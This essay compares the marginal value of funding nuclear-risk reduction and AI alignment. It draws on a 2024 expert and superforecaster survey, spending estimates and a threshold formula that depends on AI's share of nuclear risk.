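The most detailed estimates of what nuclear-specific work could achieve come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a 2024 survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. Participants first estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The middle half of answers ran from 1% to 18.5% for experts and from 0.15% to 2.3% for superforecasters.

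Participants then estimated how much each of six policies would reduce that risk. They had to count only what the policy itself would change. For example, a new treaty between Russia and the United States might be a sign that relations had improved, but the improvement would not count as an effect of the treaty.

The experts and superforecasters also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy, with and without $500 million for a nonprofit team working to get it adopted. Each table cell lists the experts' median first, then the superforecasters'.

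| Policy | Cut in nuclear risk | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% | 25% / 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% | 30% / 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% | 30% / 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban | 10% / 5% | 6.5% / 5% | 10% / 7% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% | 20% / 5% |
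| Treaty to end production of weapons material | 9% / 3% | 5% / 5% | 6.5% / 9% |

The crisis network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states reach one another over secure lines that could survive physical damage and cyberattacks. Sceptics said that some states don't use the hotlines they already have, or might use a new one to spread confusion. In a failsafe review, each government would look for ways its own systems could cause a launch by accident or by mistake, then plan fixes. Participants who expected little from the reviews said that accidents are a small part of the danger and that states already do their own reviews.

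Other answers in the survey suggest how much weight each nuclear route deserves. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance that by 2030 a state would use a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and a 1% chance of deliberate use based on accurate information. If the experts are right, mistaken use is about as likely as deliberate use, and the error route deserves substantial weight. Superforecasters thought mistaken use only a fifth as likely as deliberate use (0.1% against 0.5%). The median participant gave the same forecast whether or not missile submarines became easier to detect, which is evidence against giving the deterrence route much weight. Many participants did think easier detection would matter, but they disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

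#### What the AI policy implies about the reverse share

Under the AI policy, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would develop a shared way to assess AI in nuclear command and agree not to use high-risk models there. If the policy would remove 20% of nuclear risk, and only by preventing harm from AI, then AI must account for at least 20% of that risk. The median expert's answer therefore implies a reverse share, *r*, of at least 20%, and the median superforecaster's implies at least 7%.

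Combined with the tournament's medians for catastrophe by 2100, both figures give an *s* of at least 13% (20% × 8 / 12 for the experts and 7% × 4 / 2.13 for the superforecasters), though the agreement is a coincidence. It is also a large assumption that an answer about 10 million deaths by 2045 applies to the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100. And joint work on AI might build trust among the five states, in which case some of the 20% has nothing to do with AI. Still, this is better evidence on *r* than a guess.

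#### What $500 million would buy

The expected effect of the money is the cut in risk multiplied by the increase in the chance of adoption. For failsafe reviews, the experts' medians are a 20% cut in nuclear risk and a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of adoption, which gives an expected cut of 3%. The superforecasters' medians are 10% and 3 points, which give 0.3%. The superforecasters' best option was the crisis network, with an expected cut of 1.2%. The experts' figures for the network give 2.5%.

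These products combine medians from different people, so they may be too high or too low. When the researchers compared each expert's own two answers, the money typically multiplied the estimated chance of failsafe reviews by 1.5, which would raise 15% to 22.5% rather than 30%. The 3% would then become 1.5%.

The experts also expected the policies' effects to overlap. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' separate estimates would combine to a reduction in risk of about 65%, but the median expert expected only 50% from all six together. The superforecasters' separate estimates would combine to 36%, but they expected 42% from all six, so they saw no such overlap.

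### Current spending

An extra dollar usually achieves less in a field that is already well funded. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that the world spends $1 billion to $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, after adjusting for quality. Nearly all of that is government money. Philanthropists spent between about $57 million and $190 million in 2021, so the survey's $500 million would have been several times their total for that year.

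Research on reducing the risks of advanced AI cost about $80 million in 2023, not counting work inside AI companies. Both the field and the companies have grown since, so current spending is probably much higher.

Governments pay for most nuclear safety, but they are unlikely to pay outsiders to criticise their launch policies or lobby for a treaty they don't want. Total spending therefore makes nuclear-specific work look more crowded than it is for donors, who can still find neglected projects.

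### The rule for the next dollar

Let *A* be the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe (or extinction) and *M* the probability of a nuclear one that AI doesn't cause. The total nuclear risk is then *sA* + *M*. If one more dollar of nuclear-specific work cuts all nuclear risk by a fraction *n*, it removes:

*n*(*sA* + *M*)

If one more dollar of alignment work cuts non-nuclear AI risk by a fraction *a*, it cuts nuclear-route risk by *ca*. Together it removes:

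*a*(1 − *s*)*A* + *ca* × *sA* = *aA*(1 − *s*(1 − *c*))

The relative effectiveness *k* is *n* divided by *a*. The next dollar does more in nuclear-specific work if:

*k* > *A*(1 − *s*(1 − *c*)) / (*sA* + *M*)

If the right-hand side is 5, a dollar spent on nuclear-specific work has to cut nuclear risk by at least five times the percentage by which a dollar spent on alignment cuts AI risk.

The rule assumes that nuclear-specific work reduces AI-caused nuclear risk and other nuclear risk by the same percentage. This is roughly right for a crisis network, but limits on AI in nuclear command would mostly reduce the AI-caused risk.

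### Three ways to raise the share

How much *s* matters depends on why someone raises it. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 are 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons. With *c* at 0.5, they give these thresholds:

| What stays fixed | Lower *s* | Threshold | Higher *s* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total nuclear risk | 0% | 5.1 | 19% | 4.6 |
| Nuclear risk that AI doesn't cause (*M* = 0.145*A*) | 5% | 5.0 | 20% | 2.6 |
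| Nothing outside AI counts (*M* = 0) | 5% | 19.5 | 20% | 4.5 |

If total nuclear risk is fixed, *s* hardly affects the division. Finding out that AI would cause more of the nuclear wars doesn't make nuclear war more likely, so a dollar of nuclear-specific work still removes the same amount of risk. A higher *s* lowers the threshold only because alignment work covers the nuclear routes less well. Even with *s* at 19%, near its ceiling, changing *c* from 0 to 1 raises the threshold only from 4.2 to 5.1.

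If AI adds to the nuclear danger, *s* matters much more. Suppose AI is behind about a quarter of nuclear extinctions, so that *s* is 5% and the remaining nuclear risk, *M*, is 0.145*A*. If new evidence raises *s* to 20% and *M* stays the same, total nuclear risk grows from 0.195*A* to 0.345*A*, an increase of 77%. Nuclear-specific work now has more risk to reduce, and the threshold falls by nearly half. (This keeps *A* constant, so other AI risk has to shrink. If other AI risk stays the same and *A* grows, the threshold falls to 2.8.)

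A forecaster who raises *s* because she has adopted a broader rule of causation has only moved some wars from one category to another, so the fixed-total case applies. If she instead raises it because she has seen a government connect an unreliable model to its warning system, she has found a new danger and should use the thresholds for a fixed *M*.

Some organisations have a mandate only to reduce AI risk. For them, *M* is zero and the threshold is a little below 1/*s*, so raising *s* from 5% to 20% makes nuclear-specific work more than four times as attractive. But a donor who simply wants fewer people to die has no reason to ignore nuclear wars that AI didn't cause.

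#### If AI arrives sooner

The threshold also rises with the AI risk. The superforecasters may have underestimated that risk, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that they had underestimated AI progress. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The same people had given 0.225% for extinction from AI without that condition.

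If total nuclear risk stays the same, raising *A* by the same factor lifts the threshold from 5 to about 22. If AI-caused nuclear risk grows in proportion, so that *s* stays at 5%, the threshold is about 12. The follow-up question did not mention AI as the cause, so some of the 1% may be from other causes. Both thresholds would then be too high.

### Catastrophes give a different answer

For catastrophes, the superforecasters' medians (2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons, with *s* at 47% as in the earlier example) favour nuclear-specific work. The threshold is:

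2.13 × (1 − 0.47 × 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.4

A nuclear dollar wins even if the percentage cut it makes is only half as large as an alignment dollar's.

The threshold is low mainly because these forecasters consider nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as AI catastrophe, and less because *s* is high. If *s* were zero and total nuclear risk the same, the threshold would still be only 0.53. Coverage matters more than it did for extinction, as the threshold rises from 0.28 at *c* = 0 to 0.53 at *c* = 1. The specialists' medians (12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons, with *s* at 17%) give a threshold of 1.4.

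A funder who accepts the superforecasters' medians therefore has to decide how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that people survive. If *k* is 1, so that both kinds of work cut risk by the same percentage, alignment work is better only if extinction is more than about nine times as bad. A catastrophe that killed two billion people would be about a quarter as deadly as extinction, so someone who counts only deaths would probably choose nuclear-specific work. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born may think extinction is thousands of times worse, and would then choose alignment work.

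### What alignment work would have to achieve

The nuclear survey supplies an estimate of *n*, but *k* also requires *a*. Anyone unsure what alignment spending achieves can turn the rule around and ask how much it would have to achieve to match the best nuclear policy. For $500 million, that policy cuts nuclear risk by 3% on the experts' figures and 1.2% on the superforecasters'. Dividing by each group's threshold gives the cut in AI risk at which the two kinds of work are equally good:

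| Cut in AI risk that $500 million of alignment work must achieve | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.24% | 3% |
| Experts | 0.6% | 2.2% |

These are percentages of the risk, not percentage points. By the superforecasters' figures, $500 million of alignment work would have to lower the extinction risk from 0.38% to about 0.379%. Someone who thinks alignment research works at all may find that easy to believe. A 3% cut in AI catastrophe risk is harder to achieve, though $500 million is more than six times what the field outside the companies spent in 2023.

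The comparison favours nuclear-specific work by setting the best of six nuclear policies against alignment work in general, though a funder could pick the best alignment projects too. But it favours alignment if nuclear specialists know of smaller and cheaper projects that do better per dollar than a $500 million campaign. The estimates for the nuclear policies concern 10 million deaths by 2045, and a crisis network that prevents a regional war might do less to prevent the rare war that could end humanity.

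### Risks that neither kind of work reduces

The rule overstates the effect of alignment work by crediting it with reducing all non-nuclear AI risk. With an obedient AI, a terrorist can still design a pathogen and a dictator can still make a dictatorship permanent. In the 2020 survey of AI researchers, scenarios without misaligned AI made up about half of the existential risk.

To correct for this, let *b* be the fraction of non-nuclear AI risk that alignment work can reduce, and measure both *a* and *c* against that fraction. The threshold becomes:

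*A*(*b*(1 − *s*) + *cs*) / (*sA* + *M*)

When *b* and *c* are both one-half and *s* is 5%, the superforecasters' extinction threshold drops from 5.0 to 2.6. That is as large a change as raising *s* from 5% to 20% while *M* stays fixed. Their catastrophe threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.27.

The correction doesn't make nuclear-specific work any better. Under the corrected estimate, half of the non-nuclear AI risk can't be reduced by either kind of work, so a funder might do more good by paying for the screening of synthetic DNA orders or for work on laws that limit what governments can do with AI.

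The estimate of *a* has to match the version of the rule being used. If someone has forecast that $500 million of alignment work would cut *all* AI risk by 1%, that forecast already accounts for the risk that alignment work can't reduce. The threshold is then *A* / (*sA* + *M*), and applying *b* or *c* would count that limitation twice.

### Diminishing returns

The rule determines only where the next dollar should go. If a large funder kept following it, the favoured field would run out of good projects, *k* would change, and the other field would eventually become the better choice.

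A simple assumption shows where to stop. Suppose each doubling of a field's budget reduces its risk by the same percentage. A dollar then achieves half as much in a field that is twice as large. If the two fields are equally tractable, meaning that a doubling achieves the same percentage cut in both, *k* equals alignment spending divided by nuclear spending:

*k* = alignment spending / nuclear-specific spending

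The division is best when *k* equals the threshold. If the threshold is 5, alignment should receive five times as much as nuclear-specific work.

| Outcome and assumptions | Threshold | Nuclear-specific share of the combined budget |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters, *s* = 5% | 5.0 | 17% |
| Extinction, superforecasters, *s* = 20% with *M* fixed | 2.6 | 28% |
| Catastrophe, specialists, *s* = 17% | 1.4 | 42% |
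| Catastrophe, superforecasters, *s* = 47% | 0.4 | 71% |

Each of these divisions gives some money to both fields. If doubling the nuclear budget achieved twice the percentage cut that doubling the alignment budget does, the nuclear-specific share in the top row would rise from 17% to 29%.

Current spending can be compared with these divisions, but the result depends on whose money counts:

| Money counted | Alignment | Nuclear-specific | Implied *k* |
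|---|---|---|---|
| Outside governments and AI companies | $80 million | $57–190 million | 0.4–1.4 |
| Government money added | $80 million | $1–10 billion | 0.008–0.08 |
| Government money and $1 billion inside AI companies added | $1.08 billion | $1–10 billion | 0.1–1.1 |

The $1 billion is invented, and the $80 million includes safety research other than alignment. Every implied *k* in the table is below 5, so for extinction the next dollar should go to alignment whichever row is right. For catastrophes, using the superforecasters' medians, the top row favours nuclear-specific work, the middle row favours alignment, and the bottom row could go either way.

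A donor who counts the AI companies' spending but not governments' would reach the opposite conclusion about extinction, because $1.08 billion divided by $57–190 million gives a *k* between 6 and 19. That comparison treats the two fields inconsistently, unless the donor believes government money does almost nothing to reduce nuclear risk.

### How the tournament's participants would divide resources

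Participants in the 2022 tournament answered three questions about dividing resources among risks, once at the start and again after it ended. They first divided an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risk, then the time of 100 new researchers. Finally, they divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest allocation on every question, with one exception. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest part of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the margin but should still receive less than nuclear risk in total.

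Diminishing returns would produce that pattern. The $10,000 comes on top of existing budgets, and governments already spend heavily on nuclear safety, so the next dollar may do more good if spent on AI risk. The $50 billion has no earlier budgets to add to, so the size of each risk matters more.

The wording may also explain some of it, because the $10,000 question was about existential risk and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk. The superforecasters' medians put the threshold at about 5 for extinction and 0.4 for catastrophe, so a consistent person could favour AI on one question and nuclear weapons on the other without considering current spending.

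Neither explanation accounts for the superforecasters' earlier answers. At the start of the tournament, they also put AI first for the $50 billion. Months of discussion may have changed their minds, though not everyone who began the tournament answered the later survey.

Readers can't infer what participants thought about *s* from their answers, because participants divided resources among separate risks. Someone who wanted to fund research on false alarms from AI warning systems could have put the money under either AI or nuclear weapons.

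The researchers in the second question were generalists who could work effectively in many fields, so their time is almost as flexible as money. Most real people are more specialized. An engineer with twenty years of experience in missile warning has a personal *k* far above average and should probably stay in nuclear work, even if a donor with the same beliefs would give everything to alignment. Hadshar makes a similar point about personal fit, which can matter more to an individual than any of the forecasts.

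### How funders explain their choices

Foundations say more about the size of AI risk than about how it overlaps with nuclear risk. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on both risks, ran a contest in 2023 for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners from 135 entries and a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the tournament. He described the prize as part of the foundation's interest in challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants.

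The tournament challenges the value of *A* in the allocation rule. If a foundation lowered its estimate of AI extinction risk from the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38% and changed nothing else, its threshold would fall by a factor of about eight.

Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2024 nuclear survey, which provides estimates of *n*. A foundation might give most of its money to alignment because it thinks *A* is high, expects nuclear policies to achieve little, or considers extinction far worse than any catastrophe people survive. The effect of new evidence about *s* would depend on which reason the foundation has. The evidence could change the decision of a foundation that expects AI to add to the nuclear danger and has a *k* between 2.6 and 5, but would hardly affect one whose *k* is 0.1.
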